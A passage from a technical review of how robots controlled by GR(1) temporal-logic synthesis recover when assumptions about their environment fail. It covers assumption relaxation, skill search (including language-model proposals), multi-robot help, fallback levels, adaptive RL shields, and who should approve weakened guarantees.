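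□((obs_walkway → ○obs_walkway) ∨ (robot_assembly ∧ obs_walkway ∧ move₁ ∧ ○robot_assembly ∧ ○obs_aisle))

The second half is r. In full, r has 17 conditions, because it also lists every region where the robot and the obstacle are not, before and after the step. It therefore permits the obstacle to move from the walkway to the aisle only while the robot is in the assembly area and executing move₁. If the obstacle makes the same move later, when the robot is in the loading area, the monitor raises another alarm.

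The relaxation is broader for assumptions about the robot's own skills because r then mentions only the skills and what the robot can control, such as its position. If a skill once takes the robot to the wrong region, the new specification permits that outcome wherever the obstacles are, and the new strategy must allow for it whenever it uses that skill. Wong and colleagues' update cannot record such a failure this way because it leaves out which skill was active.

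### Searching for a missing skill

In the aisle example, the relaxed specification is unrealizable because move₁ leads into the obstacle, so the robot needs another skill. In *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks*, Pacheck, Konidaris and Kress-Gazit had developed a way to suggest missing skills when a user asks for an infeasible task, and demonstrated it on a Baxter robot that moves blocks. Meng and Kress-Gazit use this kind of search while the robot is running.

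In the specification, a skill is a sequence of states that the robot can control. For example, move₁ goes from the assembly area to the aisle and then to the loading area. The search picks transitions and new states at random, and alternates between two kinds of change:

- It takes a transition that ends where the robot can still complete the task, and changes its start to a state from which the robot currently cannot.
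- It takes a transition whose start and end are both hopeless, and changes its end to a state from which the robot can complete the task.

Either change connects a state from which the robot could not finish the task to one from which it can. Here, the transition to the loading area now starts from the walkway instead of the aisle. The older search also kept the original transition into the aisle, so the new skill could lead to either place and the search had to refine it further. Meng and Kress-Gazit delete the old transition and in one round obtain move₂, which goes through the walkway.

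The software then discards any suggested skill that the specification can do without. A motion planner tries to turn the remaining skills into actual movements. If it fails, the search continues with the impossible skill ruled out. If the search finds nothing, the robot stops and informs the user. (Other software then changes the task as well: *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a repair step that rewrites guarantees along with assumptions.)

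For the robot beside the closed door, the search could suggest a skill that goes from A to B without passing through D. If the building has a corridor behind the rooms, the motion planner may find that route. If there is no corridor, the robot gives up, although the door might open a minute later. The software never adds liveness assumptions, so waiting is a solution only if the specification already contains one, such as □◇open.

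### Three violations on a Stretch robot

Meng and Kress-Gazit demonstrated the method on a Hello Robot Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot has to put a cup on a loading table whenever the cup is empty and on an assembly table whenever it is full. A tall block stands in the way, so the robot must first move it to another table. The specification assumes that a stone and a cone never move, and that the cup fills only on the loading table and empties only on the assembly table. During one run, these assumptions failed three times.

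| What happened | New skills | Relaxation | Skill search | Resynthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stone moved to the table where the robot was going to put the block | Put the block on the table that the stone had left | 0.4 s | 16 s | 1.1 s |
| The cup became empty while the robot was carrying it to the assembly table | Drive back to the loading table in two stages | 0.4 s | 10.7 s | 1.4 s |
| The cone moved onto the robot's route | Drive around the cone, with three skills for the two directions | 0.5 s | 95 s | 2.6 s |

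The robot resumed its task each time. In the second case, it was not allowed to bring an empty cup into the assembly area, and none of its skills started from where it was standing. It drove back in two stages, which was more complicated than necessary. In another run, the search took 38 seconds but found a single skill that did the same.

Almost all of the delay came from the skill search, which is random, so how long it takes varies between runs. A factory robot can stand still for 95 seconds, but many other machines can't stop for that long.

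The demonstration shows that the steps work together on a physical robot, but one run with three violations is too few to estimate a failure rate. A motion-capture system supplied the positions of the robot and the objects, and a person entered the state of the cup on a keyboard, so the experiment did not test the method with the kind of sensor error that made the search drone mark unphotographed ground as visited.

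Meng and Kress-Gazit also describe two kinds of violation that their method cannot repair. One occurs when the robot's low-level controllers cannot carry out a new skill reliably, for instance because the robot can't localise itself in the walkway. The other occurs when the violation itself puts the robot in a forbidden state. If the obstacle enters the aisle while the robot is there, both are in the same region, and no new skill can undo that. A door that closes on the robot in D causes the same problem.

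### Letting a language model propose the skill

The random search slows down as the number of propositions grows. INPROVF, which Meng and Kress-Gazit developed with two colleagues in 2025, keeps the relaxation and the check with slugs but uses a large language model to propose the skills.

Before the robot starts, the language model describes the propositions and the current controller in ordinary English. After a violation, it receives these descriptions together with the task, the existing skills and the observed step, and returns new skills in a fixed format. The software checks the format, relaxes the violated assumptions, adds the skills and tests whether the specification is realizable. If it isn't, the software computes a counterstrategy and extracts two kinds of feedback from it:

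- Where the robot has no legal next move, the software finds the safety guarantee that the last skill broke. In one case, it reported that a new skill drove the robot into the cone.
- Where the environment can trap the robot in a set of states forever, the software lists the goals that the robot cannot reach there. In another case, it reported that the empty cup would never get back to the loading table.

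The language model then tries again, up to five times. A bad suggestion wastes time, but a repair that includes it is accepted only if the updated specification is realizable.

The researchers tested INPROVF on 12 violations, three in each of four simulated workspaces. The first two workspaces were the original factory and an enlarged version of it, both with the cup task. In the third, a laundry robot had to, for example, switch to another folding table when the first one stopped working. In the fourth, a swarm of robots patrolled an emergency room, where a patient might appear unexpectedly. The language model was OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024.

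INPROVF succeeded in 35 of 36 runs, with the one failure involving the broken folding table. It succeeded in 20 runs when the language model received the formal specification without the English descriptions, and in 26 when the model received the descriptions but no feedback on failed attempts. So the first answers were often wrong, and checking and correcting them produced much of the success.

In the original factory, which has 37 variables, the 2024 method took 144 seconds on average and INPROVF took 92. In the three larger workspaces, with 64 to 79 variables, the 2024 method never finished within the 3,000-second limit. One of these searches, allowed to continue past the limit, ran out of memory after more than five hours.

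INPROVF's advantage in the small factory is less clear than the averages suggest, because they leave out the time spent writing the English descriptions, about 82 seconds. This happens before the robot starts, and the descriptions can serve several repairs, but if the robot needs only one, INPROVF uses more computing time in total than the older method. The researchers also caution that the comparison may be unfair, since the older method ran as unoptimised code on ordinary processors while the language model ran on heavily optimised graphics hardware. Neither point explains why the older method produced no repair at all in the larger workspaces. But the researchers tested both methods on 12 violations of their own, since no standard benchmark exists.

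A successful check also does not show that the robot can physically perform the new skill. The 2024 method sends each skill to a motion planner, a step INPROVF's procedure does not include. If the specification doesn't mention a wall between two regions, a skill that drives the robot through the wall can pass the check.

Proposing skills faster doesn't speed up synthesis itself, which took about 90 seconds in the enlarged factory. *Backtracking temporal logic synthesis for uncertain environments* (Livingston, Murray and Burdick, 2012) presents an algorithm that avoids some of this work by repairing the controller instead of replacing it. An unexpected obstacle usually affects only nearby places, so the algorithm patches the part of the controller that deals with those places and keeps the rest. The paper proves the algorithm sound and demonstrates it on a small grid.

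### Getting help from a second robot

Another way to continue is to make the broken assumption true again. Cao, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Heterogeneous Capabilities in Multi-Agent Systems for Environmental Conflict Resolution*, do this with two robots. Digit, a walking robot with arms, can push doors open. The other, a quadcopter, cannot open doors but can inspect ground that Digit is unsure about.

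In their first simulation, the quadcopter has to patrol between two rooms and discovers a closed door that its model did not contain. The software then takes these steps:

1. It recognises that the quadcopter's next move would take it into the door, and replaces that move with a safe one.
2. It looks up which action removes this kind of obstacle and which robot can perform it.
3. It stores both robots' current goals on a stack. The quadcopter's new goal is to hover near the door, and Digit's includes going to the door.
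4. It synthesizes new controllers for these goals.
5. Once Digit has opened the door, it restores the stored goals and synthesizes the controllers again.

The stack lets one rescue interrupt another. In the third simulation, Digit asks the quadcopter to inspect a region, but the quadcopter meets a closed door on the way. Digit opens the door, the quadcopter inspects the region, and both return to their patrols. Cao and colleagues repeated this case with physical robots at a mock disaster site, where Digit pushed a real door open with its left arm. To save time, the robots took their new goals from a controller synthesized beforehand. The initial synthesis still took about a minute, during which the quadcopter hovered and used up its battery.

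Unlike relaxation, this method keeps the original task and assumption. The quadcopter doesn't need a plan that works with the door closed, because the door is open again. The software can handle obstacles in unexpected places, but only if an engineer has already listed that kind of obstacle and the action that removes it. In the simulation, the software also assumes that pushing always works, since it treats the door as open as soon as Digit reaches it.

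The method also assumes that some sequence of rescues makes the original goals achievable. Suppose the uncertain region lies between Digit and the door, and the quadcopter is on the other side of the door. Digit can't reach the door until the quadcopter has inspected the region, but the quadcopter can't reach the region until Digit has opened the door. Cao and colleagues expect synthesis to fail in cases like this, which signals that a person has to step in. They leave resolving deadlocks to future work.

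### What the new guarantee still assumes

A repaired controller is correct if the relaxed assumptions hold from then on. In the Stretch demonstration, the specification assumed that the cone would stay in whichever region it was in. After the cone moved, the software relaxed this assumption only for the region the cone had left and the one step it had observed. It still assumed that the cone would stay in its new place, so the new guarantee depends on the cone not moving again, even though the robot has just observed it move. One of the new skills drives the robot through the region where the cone used to be, so the repair will also fail if someone puts the cone back.

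The relaxation also depends on details unrelated to the violation. When the stone moved, r fixed 66 values: the factory's 29 input propositions before the step, the eight skills the robot began with, and the same 29 inputs after the step. If the stone later makes the same move while the cone is somewhere else, the monitor reports another violation.

In the door example, Meng and Kress-Gazit's rule gives

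□((¬open → ○open) ∨ (A ∧ ¬open ∧ ○¬open))

which means that a closed door opens at the next step unless the robot is in A. No one would believe this about a door. A person who saw it stay closed for two readings would conclude that it can stay closed wherever the robot is. The formula also goes far beyond the evidence in one respect. It permits the observed step at any time and any number of times, so after two closed readings the door may stay shut forever while the robot is in A.

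A broader relaxation causes fewer alarms but often makes the task impossible. If the obstacle may move anywhere at any time, it can enter whatever region the robot is in, and no skill can prevent that. An engineer might choose an assumption in between, such as that the obstacle can move but never enters the robot's region and never blocks the way forever. Choosing this assumption requires some idea of who is moving the obstacle and why, which one observed step does not provide. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* treats this choice as a separate problem. When several repairs are realizable, the one a tool selects may be neither the closest to the original specification nor the most robust to later violations.

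Both the 2024 method and INPROVF accept a repair once slugs finds the specification realizable, and this test can approve a useless one. Suppose the door robot can lean again, and its specification assumes that a door it leans on stays shut. After two closed readings in A without leaning, the relaxed assumption requires a closed door to open at the next step unless the robot is in A and not leaning. If the robot now leans, one assumption requires the door to open and the other requires it to stay shut:

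1. The environment has no legal move, so the robot wins the game by leaning. Slugs reports that the specification is realizable, and the software doesn't look for a new skill.
2. The robot leans on the door. The door stays shut, and the monitor reports another violation.
3. The software relaxes the assumption again, so that the door may also stay shut while the robot leans. The specification is now unrealizable, and the search for a skill finally begins.

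Before the first violation, waiting beside the door was also a winning strategy. Relaxing the assumption removed that strategy and left only the one that exploits the contradiction. Relaxation can therefore make a robot act on a flaw in its specification that had been harmless. Here the mistake adds one extra round, but a robot that can keep a liveness assumption false might never trigger another alarm. Conner and colleagues' audit of finished controllers would reject the leaning controller because it has a state with no next step. A repair program could run the same audit before it lets the robot continue.

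All these relaxations use the specification's existing propositions, so they can't express a cause that those propositions don't cover, such as a wet floor. *Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026) extends the vocabulary with a method called ReSYNC, though it uses a different kind of planner and works outside GR(1). The robot plans and acts until it fails. The software then varies the positions of the objects involved to collect related failures, and uses reinforcement learning (rewarded trial and error) to train a skill for returning the robot to a state from which it can plan again. From the data that the skill produces, the software derives new predicates and updates the planner's description of what each action does, so later plans can include the skill. The new predicates could describe the condition that made the robot fail, but training shows only how often a skill has worked and doesn't prove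 that it always will.

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, a 2026 review, counts changing environments among the field's central open challenges. According to the review, this is because preparing for all changes in advance can be too inefficient, and by the time a robot reacts to one, there may be no strategy left that provably completes the task. This problem applies to every method described here.

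## What is given up when the original task can no longer be guaranteed?

Sometimes neither a new skill nor a second robot makes the task possible under the weakened assumption, and part of the guarantee has to be given up. For example, a standard test case for synthesis tools is a mine pump that must run whenever the water is high and be off whenever methane is present, because pumping could then cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no controller can follow both rules.

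*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* compares ways to relax a pump controller's rules when high water and methane occur together, which nobody had planned for. One rule requires pumping when the water is high, and the other forbids it when there is methane. Dropping the methane rule produces a controller that always pumps, and dropping the water rule produces one that never does. A smaller change is to require pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. The controller can then behave as before except when high water and methane occur together.

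Dropping a rule amounts to replacing it with "true". If a tool did this to every assumption and guarantee, the result would always be realizable, but it would permit any behaviour. A method for weakening specifications therefore needs some measure of how much of the original remains.

### Comparing what survives

The 2026 paper compares specifications by logical strength instead of giving them a score. It starts from a violation trace, a finite sequence of observations that breaks the assumptions. An adaptation is a new specification that meets four conditions:

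1. The new assumptions permit the violation trace.
2. The new assumptions are weaker than the old ones.
3. The new guarantees are equivalent to the old ones or weaker.
4. The new specification is realizable.

Replacing everything with "true" meets all four conditions, so the researchers also rank the adaptations. They prefer stronger guarantees when two adaptations have equivalent assumptions, and stronger assumptions when the guarantees are equivalent.

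Preferring strong assumptions reverses the usual advice to assume as little as possible. The researchers argue that one violation is little evidence of what else the environment will do, and that a tool that weakens its assumptions too much too early can get stuck. In their example, the original assumption is that a signal a is always on. After a violation, a tool could assume that a or b is always on, or that a is on again and again. Every guarantee remains possible under either assumption. But if a later violation forces the tool to permit both kinds of behaviour, the strongest GR(1) assumption they find that does so is "a or b is on again and again", and under that assumption the guarantees are impossible. A tool could avoid this by keeping the original specification and all the violations, and starting each new repair from those instead of weakening its last repair.

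Stronger assumptions also fail sooner. Suppose the two-room robot assumes that a closed door opens at the next step, and two consecutive closed readings refute this. The robot could then rely on □◇open, which says that the door is open infinitely often, or on the stronger assumption that a door closed for two steps opens at the next one. The ordering ranks the stronger assumption higher, so the robot would adopt it, and a third consecutive closed reading would trigger another repair.

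### Fallback levels prepared in advance

In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2014), D’Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues proposed multi-tier control, in which the designer decides before the mission what to give up. A follow-up on robot missions, *Robust Degradation and Enhancement of Robot Mission Behaviour in Unpredictable Environments* (2015), explains the method in detail. The designer writes a stack of levels, each pairing a model of the environment with a goal. The lowest level has the most realistic model and the most modest goal. In each higher model the environment can behave in fewer ways, so a controller can guarantee more. Ciolek and co-authors adapted the idea to automated planning in 2020.

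The door example could have three levels, all of which assume that the door never closes while the robot is in the doorway D.

| Level | Assumption about a closed door | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | It opens after at most 10 closed readings | Reach the other room within 12 steps, every time |
| 2 | It opens after at most 400 closed readings | Reach the other room within 402 steps, every time |
| 1 | It may stay shut forever | Never stand in a closed doorway |

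Suppose the door closes while the robot is in B. The eleventh closed reading contradicts the level 3 assumption, so the system drops to level 2. If people reopen the door after an hour (360 readings at one every ten seconds), the robot crosses in time for the level 2 goal. If the door has jammed, the system drops to level 1 at the 401st closed reading. The robot waits beside the door throughout, so only the guarantee changes, but anyone expecting a delivery in room A can find out that it may not come.

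The software builds the stack from the bottom:

1. It synthesizes a controller for the lowest level.
2. For each higher level, it combines that level's model with the controller below and synthesizes a new controller within the result. The higher controller therefore never does anything that the lower one would not do.
3. It adds a transition to an exception state for every observation that a level's model rules out. When such an observation occurs, the software disables that level and those above it, and the controllers below carry on.

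Because of step 2, the system can drop a level at any moment without having already broken the lower level's goal. But the lower levels also restrict the robot when nothing is wrong. Suppose we add a level 0 at which the door may close on the robot, with the same goal as level 1. Its controller would have to stay out of D, so no higher controller could enter D either, and the robot would never cross. The designer therefore has to assume at every level that the door won't close on the robot, and if it does, every level fails at once.

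The robot in the 2015 paper gives up something similar. It moves between five regions and collects rewards. At the lowest of its four levels, movement is unreliable, and the robot may end up in region 4 when commanded to go to region 3. It could be damaged in region 4, so the lowest controller never gives that command. The higher controllers therefore don't give it either, even though movement is reliable in their models.

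The levels above it promise progressively more:

- At level 2, the robot receives a particular reward again and again.
- At level 3, it receives that reward within seven actions, on the assumption that the environment withholds it at most five times in a row.
- At level 4, where every region's reward is predictable, it collects other rewards as well.

Level 2 relies on the liveness assumption that repeated visits to region 1 eventually produce the reward. If the reward never comes, the system stays at level 2, whose guarantee still includes the reward. The door levels above use deadlines to avoid this problem.

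Synthesis took about three seconds on a laptop and produced a state machine with 2,427 states. The researchers also ran a similar stack on a Nao, a small humanoid robot that recognised coloured balls as rewards. When they deliberately broke the top level's assumption, the robot continued at a lower level. The system can return to a disabled level by synthesizing a new controller for it from the system's current state, but the designer has to decide when it should try.

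### Rebuilding a shield after a violation

A designer can prepare fallback levels only for failures that someone has foreseen. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025) describes software that instead works out a more modest goal after an assumption is violated. The software protects a reinforcement learning agent with a shield, a filter between the agent and its surroundings that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones.

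The shield comes from a GR(1) specification. Synthesis computes the winning region, the set of states from which some strategy can still meet the guarantees. The shield permits every action that keeps the agent in this region, so the agent can still pursue its reward. The shield keeps the liveness goals achievable but does not make the agent pursue them.

An environment checker compares each new observation with the assumptions. When one fails, the software pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

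1. A logic-learning program called ILASP receives the violation trace as an example that the assumptions must permit, and searches for weaker assumptions that do.
2. The synthesis tool Spectra tests whether the old guarantees are still realizable. If they are, it builds a new shield.
3. If they aren't, Spectra returns a counterstrategy, and ILASP weakens the guarantees until the counterstrategy no longer defeats them. This may take several rounds.
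4. Spectra computes the new winning region, and the agent continues under the new shield.

The agents were trained while the assumptions held, then tested in environments that violated one of them. In the mine pump test, high water and methane could occur together. In Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers, oxygen drained twice as fast once it fell to 48 of its 64 units.

| Agent | Mine pump: reward | Mine pump: success | Seaquest: reward | Seaquest: success |
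|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | −672 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Fixed shield from the original specification | −747 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Adaptive shield | −765 | 100% | 58.8 | 100% |
| Constrained policy optimization, a safe-learning method without a shield | −780 | 1% | 20 | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, another such method | −691 | 1% | 22.5 | 100% |

The adaptive shield was the only one of these to succeed fully in both tests. In Seaquest, a shield that the researchers had repaired before the test also succeeded every time, and its reward was 75.6. Each had only five training runs, so the difference from 58.8 could be chance. In the mine, a fixed controller built from the repaired specification also followed the rules, but its reward was −1,018. The learning agent did better because the shield left it free to choose when to pump.

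"Success" here means meeting a reduced standard. In the mine, the researchers judged success by the repaired rules, which no longer require pumping when there is methane. In Seaquest, they counted only whether the submarine kept its oxygen. The original specification also required the submarine to rescue divers repeatedly at four depths, and the printed record of the repair shows that the software removed this goal for the two deepest levels.

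The arithmetic supports this if the faster rate is permanent. The submarine moves 4 units of depth per step, so a trip to the third group of divers, at depth 68, takes 34 steps there and back. At two units of oxygen per step, the trip needs more oxygen than the tank holds. But the repair could have given up less by keeping the requirement for as long as oxygen drains at the normal rate, just as the pump was still required to remove water when there was no methane.

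### When the repair comes too late

After a repair, the agent's current state can lie outside the new winning region, although the researchers claim that it never does. The agent then has no guarantee that it can continue safely. Suppose the submarine is at depth 92 with 30 units of oxygen when its rate of oxygen use doubles. The original shield permits this state, because surfacing takes 23 steps and, at the normal rate, 23 units. At the doubled rate it takes about 46, so the submarine runs out of oxygen whatever the new shield does, even if the new specification is realizable from the surface.

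The test could not reveal this problem because, with 48 units left, the submarine has had time to descend only to depth 64, and it can return from there at the doubled rate. Meng and Kress-Gazit's method would detect the problem because it starts synthesis from the current observation.

The researchers state two other limits. The method needs a finite set of discrete states, which may be hard to define for a machine with complicated continuous motion, and the exchange between ILASP and Spectra can become slow when specifications are large or repairs are frequent. They report training times but not how long a repair takes. Repair time would matter more on a real submarine than in a game that can wait, because the submarine would keep using oxygen while the software searched.

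Like other monitors, the checker can't detect a broken liveness assumption. One version of the mine specification requires that high water always go down eventually, which is possible only if methane is repeatedly absent for two steps in a row. If this hasn't happened for a long time, the checker can issue a warning, but the warning doesn't start a repair.

### Searching for a smaller loss

The 2026 paper, which shares three authors with the adaptive shield work, criticises the kind of repair that the shield uses, which stops at the first realizable specification it finds. In one example, an arbiter shares a bus between two components and must never grant access while the bus is locked. The specification assumes that the bus is never locked. When someone locks it, an earlier method by Buckworth and colleagues (2023) replaces this assumption and the rule about locked buses with "true". The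 new arbiter may therefore grant access to a locked bus.

The paper offers two repairs meant to keep every guarantee. The first assumes that the bus is unlocked whenever the arbiter grants access. This does not work as described, because the bus may stay locked forever as long as the arbiter grants nothing, and a waiting component then never gets its turn. The arbiter could make the implication from the assumption to the guarantees true only by granting access to the locked bus, which would break the assumption. The second repair, which assumes that the bus is unlocked again and again, works.

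To find more such repairs, the algorithm explores many specifications before it chooses:

1. It weakens each violated assumption in several ways. It can add a condition under which the assumption applies, add an alternative outcome, or replace "now" with "eventually". For the door, the last change turns "a closed door opens at the next step" into "a closed door eventually opens", which is equivalent to □◇open.
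2. If any of the results are realizable with the original guarantees, it skips the next step.
3. Otherwise, it takes runs of the counterstrategy in which the guarantees fail, and weakens the guarantees until those runs no longer count as failures. It repeats this breadth-first, since each weakening may lead to several others.
4. It discards every specification that ranks below another. It then joins the remaining assumptions and guarantees into a single specification if that is realizable.

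The researchers compared the algorithm with a simpler method of their own, which removes the violated assumptions and then removes as few guarantees as possible. They did not run Buckworth and colleagues' tool.

| Case | Guarantees after removal | Guarantees after learning | Realizable specifications explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus arbiter | some lost | all kept | 546 |
| Lift | all kept | all kept | 21 |
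| Mine pump | some lost | all kept | 3,762 |
| Traffic, single | some lost | all kept | 3 |
| Traffic, updated | all kept | all kept | 21 |

The learned specification ranked higher in all five cases. This is weak evidence because removing a formula is the most drastic way to weaken it, so this ordering favors a method that can also make smaller changes.

In the mine pump example, the original rules require the pump to be both on and off when the water is high and methane is present. A specification that permits this situation and keeps both rules is realizable only if the controller can prevent the situation or break an assumption itself. Engineers should therefore audit the controller before using it.

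The search is too slow to run after a violation, so the researchers suggest predicting likely failures and computing adaptations for them beforehand. But then someone again has to foresee the failure, which is the main limit of multi-tier control.

### Who approves the loss?

In the mine pump example, a tool has to choose between a rule that prevents flooding and one that prevents an explosion. The 2026 paper argues that logic cannot settle this, because neither rule implies the other. The algorithm should keep both candidates and leave the choice to someone who understands the danger of methane. The paper also counts it as an advantage that the final specification made this choice unnecessary, but that result most needs checking.

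The adaptive shield makes the choice without human input. The researchers explain that it weakens the water rule on the assumption that pumping in methane is highly dangerous. Someone must have supplied that judgement, but the researchers' description of the algorithm includes no step where a person enters it. The new shield takes effect automatically, and the software prints which assumption failed and which formulas it removed or weakened. The researchers argue that this transparency improves trust.

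An engineer can use a record of this kind to object afterwards only if they understand it. The Seaquest record lists "GF(rescues3)" as removed by the software. A reader has to know that GF means "again and again" and that the 3 refers to divers at depth 68 to see that the submarine no longer has to rescue those divers. Neither paper tests whether people can work this out.

The 2026 paper warns that industrial specifications contain so many guarantees that the people responsible may not know the details well enough to rank them in advance. It suggests that future software could derive priorities from principles in ordinary language, such as the client's wishes or the law.

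Multi-tier control requires less work from the designer, who approves a few complete fallback goals before the mission instead of ranking every formula. The software then reports each time it drops to a lower goal. A designer who uses automatic repair could similarly mark the guarantees that no repair may weaken. For the two-room robot, one such guarantee might be the rule against standing in a closed doorway. If every remaining repair would weaken that rule, the robot should stay in its room and call someone.
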